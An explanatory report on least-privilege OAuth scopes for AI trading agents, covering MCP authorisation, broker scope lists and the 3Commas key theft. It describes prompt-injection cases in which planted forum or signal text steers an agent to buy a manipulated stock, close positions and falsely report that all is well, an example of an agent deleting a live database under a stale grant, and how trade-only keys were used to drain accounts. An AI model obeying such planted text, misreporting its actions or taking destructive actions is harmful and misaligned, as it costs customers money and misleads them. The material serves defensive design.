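# Least-privilege OAuth authorisation for AI trading agents

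## OAuth, trading agents and least privilege: the basic terms

OAuth is an open standard for delegated access. It lets a person give software limited use of an account at another company without sharing the account's password. The version in general use, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012, and most people have seen it as the page where Google or a bank asks them to press "Allow". Since 2026, large retail brokers and exchanges have let customers connect AI agents to their accounts to buy and sell, in many cases through OAuth.

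The intended authority is what the customer has in mind when approving the agent's access, perhaps one small purchase. The granted authority is everything that the agent's credential and the broker's own controls allow the agent to do. The granted authority is usually wider, so an agent can lose money by doing things the customer did not intend, without breaking a technical rule.

### What a trading agent is

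*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines AI agents as software components that incorporate language models and can plan and execute actions on their own, based on a user's input and the context. A trading agent does this in a loop. A program gives the model the customer's instruction and a list of tools, each a named operation such as fetching a quote or placing an order. The model's output either answers the customer or names a tool and the values to send to it. If it names a tool, the program calls that tool, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. An agent that watches a share price may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it places an order.

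The tools often come from an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to outside services, and a broker that runs an MCP server can offer quotes, balances and orders to any agent that supports the standard. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's program first requests the list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts, which for an order tool might be a ticker symbol, a side (buy or sell), a quantity and a price. The program then calls a tool by sending its name and the input values.

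The specification calls this arrangement "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks which tool to call and when. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. But these are only recommendations, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how people interact with the tools, so a company can build an agent that sends orders without human review.

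The model does not need to see the credential that gives access to the account, because the surrounding program keeps it and attaches it to each request. This helps keep the credential secret, but it also means the broker receives the same valid credential whether or not the model has understood the customer.

### One grant from start to finish

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) names four roles. The resource owner is the customer. The client is the agent's application, although in finance "client" normally means the customer. The authorisation server is the part of the broker's system that logs the customer in and issues credentials, and the resource server is the part that holds the account and accepts orders. Where a broker offers its tools through MCP, the MCP server acts as the resource server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

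1. The agent's application calls the broker's MCP server with no credential. The server refuses with a 401 error, the web's code for a missing or invalid credential. The refusal points to a document that names the right authorisation server, and it should also list the permissions that the request needs.
2. The application opens the customer's browser at the broker's authorisation page. The link carries the application's identifier, the permissions it requests, the address to return to and the name of the MCP server it means to use. It also carries a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of a random secret that the application has just generated and keeps to itself.
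3. The customer logs in on the broker's own page and reads the consent screen, which might state that the application wants to view the account and place trades. The customer approves or refuses. The application never receives the password.
4. The broker redirects the browser back to the application with a one-time code. Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes. If anyone presents the code twice, the broker must refuse and should revoke whatever it has already issued in exchange for it.
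5. The application sends the code straight to the broker, outside the browser, along with the secret whose fingerprint it sent earlier. The broker hashes the secret and compares. A thief who copied the code out of the browser has no matching secret, so the code is useless to him. If the hashes match, the broker issues an access token, the credential that the application will present in place of the password, and often a refresh token as well.
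6. To place an order, the application sends the order tool's name and values with the access token in the header of the request. The server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that the broker issued it for this server, and that it covers orders. The order then meets the broker's pre-trade controls, which can reject it for its size, price, rate or credit, before it reaches the market.
7. Access tokens are often short-lived; Hardt's example lasts 3,600 seconds. When one expires, the application presents the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token with the same permissions or narrower ones. The customer need not do anything.
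8. The customer ends the arrangement by revoking the grant, typically from a list of connected applications in the broker's settings.

The last step, revocation, may not take effect immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers that follow it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens, because revocation works differently depending on how a broker builds its tokens. Some tokens are reference numbers that the trading server must look up with the authorisation server at every call, so a revoked token fails at the next lookup. Others contain their own list of permissions in a form that the trading server can verify alone. This saves a lookup, but the trading server may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last an hour and there is no extra link between the two servers, an agent could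 keep placing orders for up to an hour after its customer pressed "disconnect". Revoking a token under the standard also does not cancel an order that has already reached the market.

The customer consents once, but the agent may go on placing orders and refreshing its access for months. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, sees this as the point where agents strain the design, because an agent may act hundreds of calls after the grant in ways the customer never pictured. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that hosts standards for agents, also notes that traditional OAuth deployments often assumed fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task can run for a long time and need further permissions on the way.

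### Passwords and API keys

The older way to give software access to an account was to give it the password. Hardt's objections to this are especially serious for a brokerage account. The software has to store the password, typically in readable form. It can do everything the customer can, which at a broker may include withdrawing money, and the customer cannot limit it to some actions or to a fixed period. To cut off one application, the customer has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes the whole account.

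OAuth 2.0 originally let an application collect a user's password and exchange it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) now forbids this because it exposes the password to the application, gets people used to typing passwords outside the login page, and does not work with two-factor login.

An API key, which falls between a password and a token, is a long random string that the customer generates in the broker's settings and pastes into the software. The software then sends it with every request. Keys avoid several of the problems with passwords, since the customer can usually delete one without affecting the rest, and some exchanges issue keys that can trade but not withdraw. However, a key typically works until somebody deletes it, and it may pass through a clipboard, a configuration file and another company's database on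 the way to the agent.

Keys are still common among agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. The figures cover organisations, so they are weak evidence about retail traders. MCP also allows keys, because its authorisation rules are optional and cover servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the customer's own computer should instead take its credentials from the local environment, which can easily mean an API key in a settings file.

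The contrast between tokens and keys can be overstated, because an agent that trades for months needs a refresh token that works for months, and that is also a long-lived secret. The refresh token is better protected, though, because the application sends it only to the authorisation server, not to the trading server. The 2025 guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues adds a requirement for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as a program on a customer's laptop. The broker must either tie the refresh token to one sender or replace it as the application uses it.

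### Scope and least privilege

An application requests permissions in the form of scopes, which the consent screen describes to the user. A scope is a label attached to a token that names the kinds of action the token permits. In Hardt's standard, scopes are text strings whose meanings are defined by each authorisation server. The server may grant less than the application asked for, as long as it reports what it granted. A broker might define one scope for reading balances and quotes and another, a trade scope, for placing, changing and cancelling orders. OAuth would also allow it to define a scope for buying up to $100 of a single company's shares. So when a token permits too much, the broker's list of scopes is the first place to look.

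The usual standard for judging such a list is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer was working on a version of Multics, an early shared operating system, that auditors could certify as secure. He remarked that most violations of the principle seemed to come from short-term programming convenience.

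The classic statement followed in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder made least privilege one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course, they say that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it reduces interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody has misused a privilege. The emphasis on accidents matters for trading agents because the principle applies even when there is no attacker, as when a model misreads an instruction.

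Separation of privilege, another of the eight principles, applies to agents too. A lock that needs two keys held by different parties is more robust than a lock that needs one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. A confirmation prompt before each order works the same way, because the order goes through only if the agent proposes it and the customer approves it. But the customer must then be available to approve every order, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that watches the market all day.

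The 2025 OAuth guidance recommends least privilege, advising brokers to limit each token to the minimum access the application needs, and to particular servers and actions. Model Context Protocol rules add a procedure called step-up authorisation for widening permission only on demand. The application should start with the scopes it needs. If it attempts something beyond them, the server should refuse with a 403 error marked "insufficient_scope" and name the missing scopes. The application can then send the customer back to the consent screen to approve them.

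Two details of the procedure can leave an application with more permissions than it needs. First, if the server does not indicate which scopes a request needs, the application asks for every scope on the server's published list. Second, at each step-up the application requests the new scopes together with those it asked for before, so permissions accumulate over the life of a grant. An application can request a narrower token when it refreshes, but the step-up flow does not require it to give up a scope once the task is over.

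The Agentic AI Foundation advises operators to separate read access from write access, and to enforce scope in a place they control instead of relying on the agent to stay within it. An MCP server can do this by showing an agent only the tools that the agent's scopes permit, so an agent with only a read scope never sees a tool for placing orders. Otsuka and colleagues complained in April 2026 that an agent that had logged in to an MCP server got access to every tool on it, with no check on each one. The July 2026 rules allow a server to filter its tool list by scope but do not require it.

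Ibrahim and Li raise the deeper objection that scopes are a poor fit for agents altogether. A token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, but an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. For trading, this seems half right. A broker's interface offers a short, known list of operations, so few kinds of action will be unexpected. But the values inside an order (which share, how much, when) vary, and a scope that names only a kind of action does not constrain them.

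### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the customer's request and the material it looks up as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. A trading agent may read news stories, company filings and forum posts, so anyone who can publish in those places can write part of its input. Ibrahim and Li argue that prompt-only guardrails, such as a standing order to ignore suspicious text, cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once the agent has powerful tools, and that limits are needed outside the model. Otsuka and colleagues explain that OAuth confirms that a token is valid and carries the right scopes, but does not stop an attacker's text from inducing a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target. Security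 engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.

### Four meanings of "unauthorised"

When a customer complains of an unauthorised transaction, the complaint can mean at least four things, and OAuth treats them very differently. Suppose a share closed yesterday at $50. A customer with $20,000 in cash, at a broker with no special limits on agents, types: buy $100 of this share when it falls 2%. The trigger price is $50 × 0.98 = $49, at which $100 buys slightly more than two shares. The intended authority is one purchase of that share, for $100, at about $49. (Even this takes some charity, since the customer never said whether the 2% runs from yesterday's close or from today's high.)

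The plainest meaning is an order that the token does not permit. Suppose the customer has given the agent only a read scope. The price reaches $49, the model calls the order tool, and the broker's server refuses with a 403 error. OAuth blocks the order whatever led the model to place it. The customer wanted this one, but the server has no way to check that. The application sends the customer back to the consent screen, and the customer approves a trade scope. The agent is now authorised to spend up to $20,000 on any shares the broker offers, which is 200 times the sum in the instruction. It can also sell whatever the account already holds. This authority lasts until somebody revokes it.

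The agent can now place a permitted order that the customer did not want. The model might enter 100 in a quantity field that counts shares and buy $4,900 of stock instead of $100. Or it might buy $100 again on every pass of the loop that finds the price under $49, because its instructions didn't tell it to stop after one purchase. In both cases, the token passes every check. A pre-trade control could still catch the $4,900 order if the broker had set a low enough ceiling, but the broker provides that protection, and it would work the same with an API key. Dissanayaka makes the general point that a valid grant does not show that the agent should have chosen the action.

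A third party can also induce a permitted order. For example, a forum post might contain hidden text telling any trading agent to put its whole cash balance into a thinly traded stock that the poster already owns and plans to sell as the price rises. The order reaches the broker from the right application with the right token, so the OAuth check can't distinguish it from an honest mistake or a purchase the customer asked for. A misreading may cost any amount, but someone who profits from the order has every reason to push it to the limit of the granted authority, here the full $20,000.

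Finally, a thief may copy the access token, say from a log file, and place orders without the agent. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use, so the broker's server will accept the thief's orders while the token is valid. Short lifetimes reduce this exposure. Extensions that tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the application can make a copy useless without the key. The 2025 guidance recommends these extensions, but the basic standard does not include them.

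Legal definitions of an unauthorised transfer may draw these lines differently. OAuth by itself blocks only orders outside the token's scope, so a narrower scope can block more of them. If the broker offered a permission to spend $100 in total on this one share, its server would refuse the $4,900 order, the repeat purchases and the order for thinly traded stock. A thief could spend at most $100, and only on a share the customer had chosen. The server would still let the agent buy at $50, before any fall, unless the broker wrote the 2% condition into the permission and checked the price itself.

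## Read and trade scopes at CrossTrade and retail brokers

CrossTrade, a company that connects AI agents to futures-trading software, issues tokens with one of two scopes, mcp:read or mcp:trade. Neither scope specifies an amount, so CrossTrade has no equivalent of a permission to spend $100 on one share. The retail brokers Alpaca, TradeStation and Tradier, which have public OAuth interfaces, offer more scopes, but their trade scopes are nearly as broad.

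CrossTrade's customers trade futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, a commodity or some other price. They use NinjaTrader, a program on their own computer, or Tradovate, an online broker. CrossTrade's *MCP Capabilities* explains that an agent can reach both through the company's MCP server.

### What CrossTrade's two scopes permit

CrossTrade's *MCP Scopes* assigns every tool to one scope or the other.

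- mcp:read lets an agent see accounts, positions, orders and completed trades, along with quotes and other market data. It also opens the customer's trade journal, the history of signals received from charting services, the results of earlier backtests (trial runs of a strategy on past prices) and the source code of the customer's strategies.
- mcp:trade adds placing, changing and cancelling orders, and closing or reversing positions. It also lets the agent deploy and stop automated strategies, write and compile their code, start new backtests, change settings, draw on charts and send alerts.

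The trade scope lets an agent deploy a strategy, which is a program that places orders by its own rules and can keep trading without the agent. CrossTrade promises that revocation is immediate, but revocation works by refusing the agent's later tool calls. A strategy already running in NinjaTrader makes no such calls, so it would presumably keep trading until somebody stopped it.

The read scope carries some risk too. CrossTrade's *AI Trading Agent Safety for Funded Futures Accounts* calls it safer than the trade scope but "not absolutely safe", because the agent can produce a wrong analysis, which the customer may then act on. There is also a privacy risk that the company doesn't discuss there, since an agent that can read strategy code and post to the web could be tricked into leaking the code.

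### The checks on a request

A request to place an order passes through four checks, which CrossTrade's *OAuth Scopes for AI Trading Agents* sets out in order.

1. The server uses the OAuth token to establish which agent is calling. It refuses a token that has expired or that the customer has revoked.
2. The server compares the token's scope with the tool. It refuses a read token that calls an order tool.
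3. The server checks that the customer pays for the Elite plan. Customers on cheaper plans can complete the consent screen, but every tool call then fails.
4. The customer's own account controls apply, as they would to a signal from a charting service.

CrossTrade's account controls work differently from a broker's pre-trade controls. According to CrossTrade's *NinjaTrader and Tradovate Account Manager*, the software checks each account's profit and loss every 2.5 seconds during the day. When the loss reaches a threshold the customer has set, the software closes the positions and locks out further signals. This can cut short a losing trade and block the next one, but it does not reject the first bad order.

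CrossTrade also hides the write tools from read tokens, which MCP allows. The scope check would refuse an order anyway, but with the tools hidden, the model rarely tries to place one. This means fewer failed calls and less risk that the agent keeps trying to get around a refusal.

### Limits that CrossTrade states

CrossTrade acknowledges that its scopes apply to tokens rather than accounts, so a customer with one practice account and two real ones cannot limit a trade token to the practice account. The company leaves that restriction to the agent's prompt and the rules of the firm that holds the account.

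The trade scope includes everything in the read scope, so a customer cannot let an agent place orders without also letting it read the journal and strategy code. A backtest also needs the trade scope because it creates a new job on the system, even though it places no real orders. CrossTrade's safety guide says that customers who grant mcp:trade for work that places no orders have granted too much, but its scope guide recommends mcp:trade for a customer who only wants backtests.

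To change a token's scope, the customer revokes the token and consents again. CrossTrade suggests using two applications instead, one with a lasting read token and another with a trade token that the customer revokes at the end of each session. This limits how long the agent can trade, provided the customer remembers to revoke the trade token.

### Scopes at three retail brokers

The scope lists below come from Alpaca's *Using OAuth2 and Trading API*, TradeStation's scope page, and Tradier's *OAuth Authentication*. "No" means the broker's published list has no scope with that limit.

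| | Alpaca | TradeStation | Tradier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope names | account:write, trading, data | MarketData, ReadAccount, Trade, OptionSpreads, Matrix | read, write, market, trade, stream |
| What the trade scope covers | Placing, cancelling and modifying orders | Executing orders on the user's account or accounts | Placing and managing trades |
| Limit by account | No | No | No |
| Limit by instrument | No | Only a separate scope for options functions | No |
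| Limit by size | No | No | No |
| Limit by time | No | No | No, but access tokens last 24 hours |

Alpaca and Tradier separate some permissions that CrossTrade combines. Alpaca puts watchlists and account settings under account:write, so an agent that edits a watchlist there does not need permission to place orders. Tradier's write scope expressly excludes trades. A copy of another version of Alpaca's page lists an optional setting that restricts a request to either the live account or the paper one (an account with simulated money). The version on Alpaca's own site omits this setting, so it may no longer work.

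Tradier comes closest to a time limit. Its access tokens last a day, after which the customer must authorise the application again. However, approved partners can get refresh tokens that never expire. Tradier also tells people who write software for their own use that they don't need OAuth, since an API token from the settings page works for every call. A customer who builds a personal trading agent there may therefore never see a list of scopes.

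An application can request fewer scopes than the full list, but the brokers' ready-made examples request broad access. The sample link in TradeStation's *Auth Code Flow* requests all five trading and data scopes. An early version of Alpaca's own command-line tool, documented in Alpaca's *oauth* (2026), requests all three of Alpaca's scopes by default. Developers who copy these examples will end up with a trade scope even if their software doesn't trade.

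### How MCP servers enforce scopes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation specification lets each server choose its scopes but sets rules for checking them. It also ties each token to a single server, which matters once an agent has several connections. If a customer connects an agent to CrossTrade and to a news service whose server is malicious, that server can keep the token the agent sends it, but CrossTrade will not accept that token.

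An MCP server must not forward an agent's token to the broker behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that an agent whose token worked at both could go straight to the broker and bypass the server's rate limits and request checks. This would matter a great deal if only the MCP server capped the agent's orders.

The server authorises each request based on the token sent with it. Until July 2026, MCP also had sessions, which could hold state across several calls. The protocol dropped them after Alexander (2026) proposed doing so in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. Applications had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until the user closed the program. Permission to trade "for this session" would therefore have covered one order in ChatGPT but perhaps a whole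 day's orders in a desktop application. A request for more scope "during a session" now means a request in the middle of a task.

When an application starts the step-up flow to get more scope, the server should list all the scopes for the operation at once, so that the customer doesn't have to approve them one by one. The application should retry only a few times before it treats the refusal as permanent. The server must also account for broad scopes that include narrower ones, as mcp:trade includes mcp:read.

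The specification lets a server determine which scopes a request needs based on the values in the request. For example, a broker could accept an order for one contract under a basic trade scope but require a second scope for an order of ten. The published scope lists of CrossTrade, Alpaca, TradeStation and Tradier make no such distinction.

Step-up authorisation works badly with only two scopes, because the only step is from read access to full access. A customer whose agent needs to run a single backtest must also approve order placement. Hiding the write tools makes stepping up harder still, because the server can request more scope only after refusing a call, and an agent rarely calls a tool it can't see. The customer will usually have to notice the problem and widen the grant by hand. This may be an advantage for a trading account, since text planted by an attacker can't trigger a request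 for more permission as easily.

Some applications have not supported step-up consent at all. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in February that it offered no way to approve more scope while connected, so they had to log out and repeat the whole consent process.

The step-up flow also does not check that the customer is still present. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database under a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope covers the deletion, so the server allows it. Likewise, if a customer approves mcp:trade before the market opens, the server will not prompt them to confirm an order at noon, though the agent's own program may do so.

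### Six orders under one trade token

Consider a customer with a $50,000 futures account who is willing to lose at most $1,500, figures that appear in one of CrossTrade's sample prompts. The customer gives an agent a trade token and tells it to buy one Micro E-mini S&P 500 contract today in that account. The contract, whose symbol is MES, gains or loses $5 for each point that the index moves. The full-size version, ES, moves by $50 a point. The agent might send any of these orders:

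| Order | Departure from the instruction | Gain or loss per point | Fall in the index that loses $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 MES | None | $5 | 300 points |
| Buy 30 MES | Size | $150 | 10 points |
| Buy 1 ES | Instrument | $50 | 30 points |
| Buy 1 MES in the customer's other account | Account | $5 | 300 points |
| Buy 1 more MES next week, with the first still open | Time | $10 for the two | 150 points |
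| Close every open position | Kind of action | None once closed | Does not apply |

The trade scope allows all six orders, and a read token would block them all, including the one the customer wanted. The scope check does not distinguish the second order from the first, even though the second would use up the customer's whole loss allowance if the index fell by ten points, which can happen within minutes.

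Other controls may catch some of these orders. The broker may refuse thirty contracts if the account lacks the required deposit. If the customer has set a $1,500 loss limit in CrossTrade's account controls, the software will close the position soon after the loss reaches that figure, though in a fast market the loss could exceed $1,500 before the next check. The customer sets these controls separately for each account, so the fourth order is subject to whatever limits the other account has, which may be none. None of the eight controls named on CrossTrade's product page caps the size of a single order.

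The three brokers' trade scopes would not distinguish equivalent orders in shares. TradeStation comes closest to an exception, because an application without the OptionSpreads scope presumably could not trade options. But TradeStation includes that scope by default when it sets up an application's API key.

### The argument over coarse scopes

CrossTrade defends its two scopes as easy to reason about, easy to revoke and "hard to misconfigure". It offers no user research for this, but the argument is plausible, because the customer only has to decide whether the agent may trade, and most people can do that. A longer list of scopes also has drawbacks. Model Context Protocol's security guidance says that users turn down consent screens that list too many scopes. When an application needs a scope it lacks, it may also have to send the customer back to the consent screen, and customers who see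 that screen often may stop reading it.

Even a simple scope only helps if the consent screen describes it correctly. CrossTrade's *MCP Authentication and OAuth* says that its screen shows the scope with a short summary of what it allows. In *Does Alpaca oAuth flow show scopes during user login?*, an undated post on Alpaca's forum, a developer had requested only the data scope, but Alpaca's screen said the application would be able to place transactions, so a customer could not have told from it whether the application could trade.

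The other argument for CrossTrade's scheme is that the check does not depend on the model. CrossTrade's *Built for AI* points out that the server enforces the scope when a request arrives, so a read token cannot place an order. This holds even if the model is confused or subject to prompt injection. I think this is the best thing about the scheme, but it is an argument for server-side checks in general, and those need not be coarse. A server can check an order against a ten-contract maximum as mechanically as it checks a tool against a scope.

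Under a trade token, CrossTrade relies on the prompt for finer limits. Its safety guide tells customers to have the agent check the account before acting, restate each order with its account, instrument, side and quantity, and wait for the word "go", never treating an earlier yes as approval for the next order. A customer who read each restatement carefully would catch most of the unwanted orders in the table. But the agent takes these steps only if the model follows the prompt, which a faulty model may not do.

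In CrossTrade's example of prompt injection, a trading signal arrives with a comment containing orders to ignore the agent's instructions, close all positions and report that all is well. CrossTrade's remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the agent to treat such text as data. Ibrahim and Li's objection to prompt-only guardrails applies to this remedy. CrossTrade appears to accept that its safeguards have limits, since it advises against autonomous trading at any scope in funded accounts, where a trading firm supplies the capital.

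The security guidance for MCP gives further reasons against broad scopes. A thief can do more with a broad token, and revoking it interrupts every task that relies on it. Logs also become less useful, because a single scope that covers everything shows little about what the user meant to allow. The guidance lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts as a common mistake, and putting backtests and order placement under one scope fits that description. None of the four companies' trade scopes mentions withdrawals, but a stolen token could still do harm without them, since thieves have made money from credentials that could only trade.

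Some of these problems would be easy to fix. CrossTrade could add a third scope for backtests and strategy code, and let customers choose on the consent screen which trading account the agent may use. Customers would probably find both as easy to understand as the present choice. Robinhood and Coinbase similarly limit the agent by giving it its own account. Limits on amounts are harder, because a server that enforces a $1,500 total has to keep a running total across orders, and the proposals for finer grants have to specify who keeps it.

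## The 3Commas key leak: theft with permission to trade but not to withdraw

In late 2022, thieves drained cryptocurrency accounts using stolen credentials that let them place trades. They did not need permission to withdraw money. The victims were customers of 3Commas, an Estonian company whose bots trade for people on exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase. The bots follow rules that customers set in advance, such as buying when a price crosses a threshold, and no AI agent took part. The stolen credentials were API keys, not OAuth tokens, but an OAuth token with a trade scope gives its holder much the same power, so a stolen token could allow the same kind of theft.

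### What leaked and when 3Commas admitted it

To use a bot, a customer created an API key on the exchange and gave it to 3Commas. *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* (2023), a proposed class action by thirteen customers, alleges that 3Commas told Binance users to give the key permission to trade, borrow on margin and deal in futures. The bots did not need permission to withdraw, and the company advertised this as a safeguard. A second complaint, *Tritt v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* (2023), quotes a promise on the company's website that funds were secure because 3Commas "cannot initiate withdrawals".

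The first complaints reached 3Commas on 20 October 2022, after somebody used customers' keys to trade an obscure token called DMG on the exchange FTX. 3Commas denied any breach and blamed phishing, according to The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022). The company had found copies of its website that tricked people into entering their keys.

3Commas still held this view in December. Its *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges* argued that a thief who copied its database could not decrypt the secrets in it. It also said that customers had never connected many of the abused keys to 3Commas, and that at least two victims had never used the service. Phishing may well explain some of the first thefts, but it is a poor explanation for others. *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* describes a customer who lost $300,000 even though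 he had no reason to type his key into any website, because Binance had passed it to 3Commas automatically.

On 28 December an anonymous poster published about 10,000 keys and claimed to have around 100,000. 3Commas' chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed the same day that the data was real. The next day, the company admitted in its *Notice on API data disclosure incident* that a third party had disclosed some users' keys, secrets and passphrases. (The secret is the part of an exchange key that signs requests, and some exchanges add a passphrase.) The company acknowledged that it had earlier pointed to phishing and malware, and said it had asked the exchanges to revoke every key connected to 3Commas.

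SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) reported that Sorokin had confirmed a set of 100,000 keys. The company's notice doesn't give a number, so the 100,000 figure is better treated as the poster's claim.

Nobody has publicly established how the keys leaked. The poster alleged that someone at 3Commas had sold them, but the company said it had found no evidence. ForkLog's *API-Key Leaks and Exchange Inaction* (2023) reports that former developers anonymously told HAPI, a blockchain security group, that an insider could have leaked the keys. The *Freeman* plaintiffs blame poor encryption, because a browser's developer tools show the keys in plain text as a customer submits them. This is weak evidence, since those tools show data before the browser encrypts it for sending.

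### Losses and compensation

Estimates of the losses rose as more victims came forward. On 1 November, 3Commas estimated losses from the first attacks at about $6 million across all exchanges. Three weeks later, Kessler (2022) reported in *Alameda-Backed Crypto Trading Firm 3Commas Says It's Pretty Sure It Wasn't Breached* that customers had lost at least $3 million. A group of traders gave the often repeated figure of $22 million in December, and *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* adopts it on the basis of a blog post.

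HAPI, which produced the most detailed count, had verified losses of $27,285,845 among 86 people in 32 countries by 10 January 2023. Six of them had each lost more than $1 million, and their losses made up about two-thirds of the total. Binance customers lost roughly $23.5 million.

Even this figure is probably too low. HAPI's breakdown by exchange includes no FTX customers, although they lost heavily in the October thefts. It also lists total losses of $1.5 million at Coinbase's trading service, while the three plaintiffs in *Tritt v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* allege that they alone lost about $2.7 million from Coinbase accounts. If the allegations are right, the full loss was probably above $30 million.

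Few keys seem to have led to a theft. 3Commas said in December that the attacks had affected under 0.02% of its almost one million active keys, which is fewer than 200.

FTX was the only exchange that publicly promised compensation. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, offered affected customers up to $6 million in total (The Block, *FTX will compensate phishing victims up to $6 million, says Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022). He called it a "one-time thing" and limited it to FTX accounts. FTX filed for bankruptcy eighteen days later, so it is doubtful that everyone was fully compensated. In the notice admitting the leak, 3Commas offered no money and urged victims to go to the police.

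The customers' lawsuit is still at an early stage. A district court dismissed the case because it thought it had no jurisdiction over 3Commas, an Estonian company. In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), reversed that decision by two votes to one and sent the case back. The judges decided only whether the customers could sue in California, not whether 3Commas was at fault.

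### How a trade can move money out of an account

A thief who can trade from someone else's account can make that account buy coins from him at far above the market price. Suppose a little-traded coin is worth $0.10. The thief opens his own account on the same exchange, buys 20,000 units for about $2,000, and offers them for sale at $0.50 each. He then uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them.

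- The victim's account spends 20,000 × $0.50 = $10,000.
- It now holds coins worth 20,000 × $0.10 = $2,000.
- The victim has lost $8,000, and the thief has gained $8,000 before fees.

The thief can then withdraw the money from his own account, so he doesn't need permission to withdraw from the victim's. 3Commas' co-founder had assured customers that their funds "can't leave your exchange". This was true in a sense, because the money first moved to another account on the same exchange.

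This works best with coins that few people trade. An exchange fills a buy order from the cheapest offers first, so in a busy market the victim's account would buy from many other sellers near $0.10 before it reached the thief's offer. In a quiet market, it would reach the thief's offer after buying from only a few others. 3Commas suggested that the thieves may have waited for a slow period, when prices were easier to manipulate.

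The thief can also repeat the trade. If the victim's account sells the 20,000 coins back to him at $0.10, it has $2,000 in cash, and he has his coins again. A second purchase at $0.50 turns that $2,000 into coins worth $400. This fits both complaints, which describe hundreds or thousands of rapid trades. One *Freeman* plaintiff alleges a loss of about $143,000, of which almost $26,000 was trading fees. HAPI gives an example in which a victim's holdings fell from 50 bitcoin to 7, with the other 43 going to the counterparties.

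Barring withdrawals still helps somewhat, because the thief needs an account on the exchange, which usually means passing an identity check, and the exchange can freeze the proceeds if it notices in time. *AI Trading Agents*, a guide to the risks from the exchange Bitfinex, points out that many of the leaked 3Commas keys allowed more than the bots required. But removing the extra permissions would not have prevented this theft, because the bots and the thieves both needed only permission to trade.

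### Hijacked brokerage accounts

Thieves use a similar method with shares. They buy a small company's stock, make hijacked brokerage accounts buy it too, and sell their own shares as the price climbs. The account owners are left with overpriced stock. Unlike the 3Commas thieves, who had to sell directly to the victim, these thieves can sell to anyone drawn in by the rising price.

FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, listed the use of hijacked accounts in such "pump-and-dump" schemes among the risks in its 2026 oversight report. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA saw a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year. Criminals increasingly steal the logins of brokers' representatives and use them to push up the prices of small-cap shares or thinly traded options. Each login opens every account the representative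 handles, so a thief can reach many customers through a single break-in, as with the 3Commas database.

These thieves steal logins, not OAuth tokens. A login may well allow withdrawals, but the thieves often trade instead, perhaps because a transfer to a new bank account is more likely to be flagged as suspicious.

### Token defences that would have helped

The leaked keys were useful to thieves partly because they lasted a long time. One customer in *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ* had forgotten about a key he set up more than two years earlier. In December 2022 it was used to place trades, and he lost $155,000. Six of HAPI's cases involved keys from 2019 or 2020. But making keys expire after a year would have done little, because about 78% of the compromised keys dated from 2022.

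An access token that lasts an hour would be much harder to exploit, because a thief who collected tokens for weeks and then waited for a quiet night would find them all expired. However, a thief who copied the database would also get the longer-lived refresh tokens. Hardt's OAuth standard gives some protection here, because it requires a service that runs on its own servers, as 3Commas does, to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token. The thief would therefore also need the service's credential, which the service could replace much faster than its customers could replace 100,000 keys.

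Rotating refresh tokens can reveal that one has been copied. Each time the application uses its refresh token, the authorisation server issues a new one and cancels the old one. If the old token is used again, this indicates that two parties have it, and the server can end the grant. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token at noon and uses it at 12:10, and the real application tries the same token at 12:30. The server detects the reuse and cuts both off, but the thief has had at least twenty minutes to trade, which may be enough to empty an account. If the application never refreshes, the server never detects the copy. For that reason, the 2025 guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommends that unused refresh tokens expire, which would have disabled the forgotten key.

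A better defence is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that only the application holds. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9449 in 2023, does this in four steps.

1. The application generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
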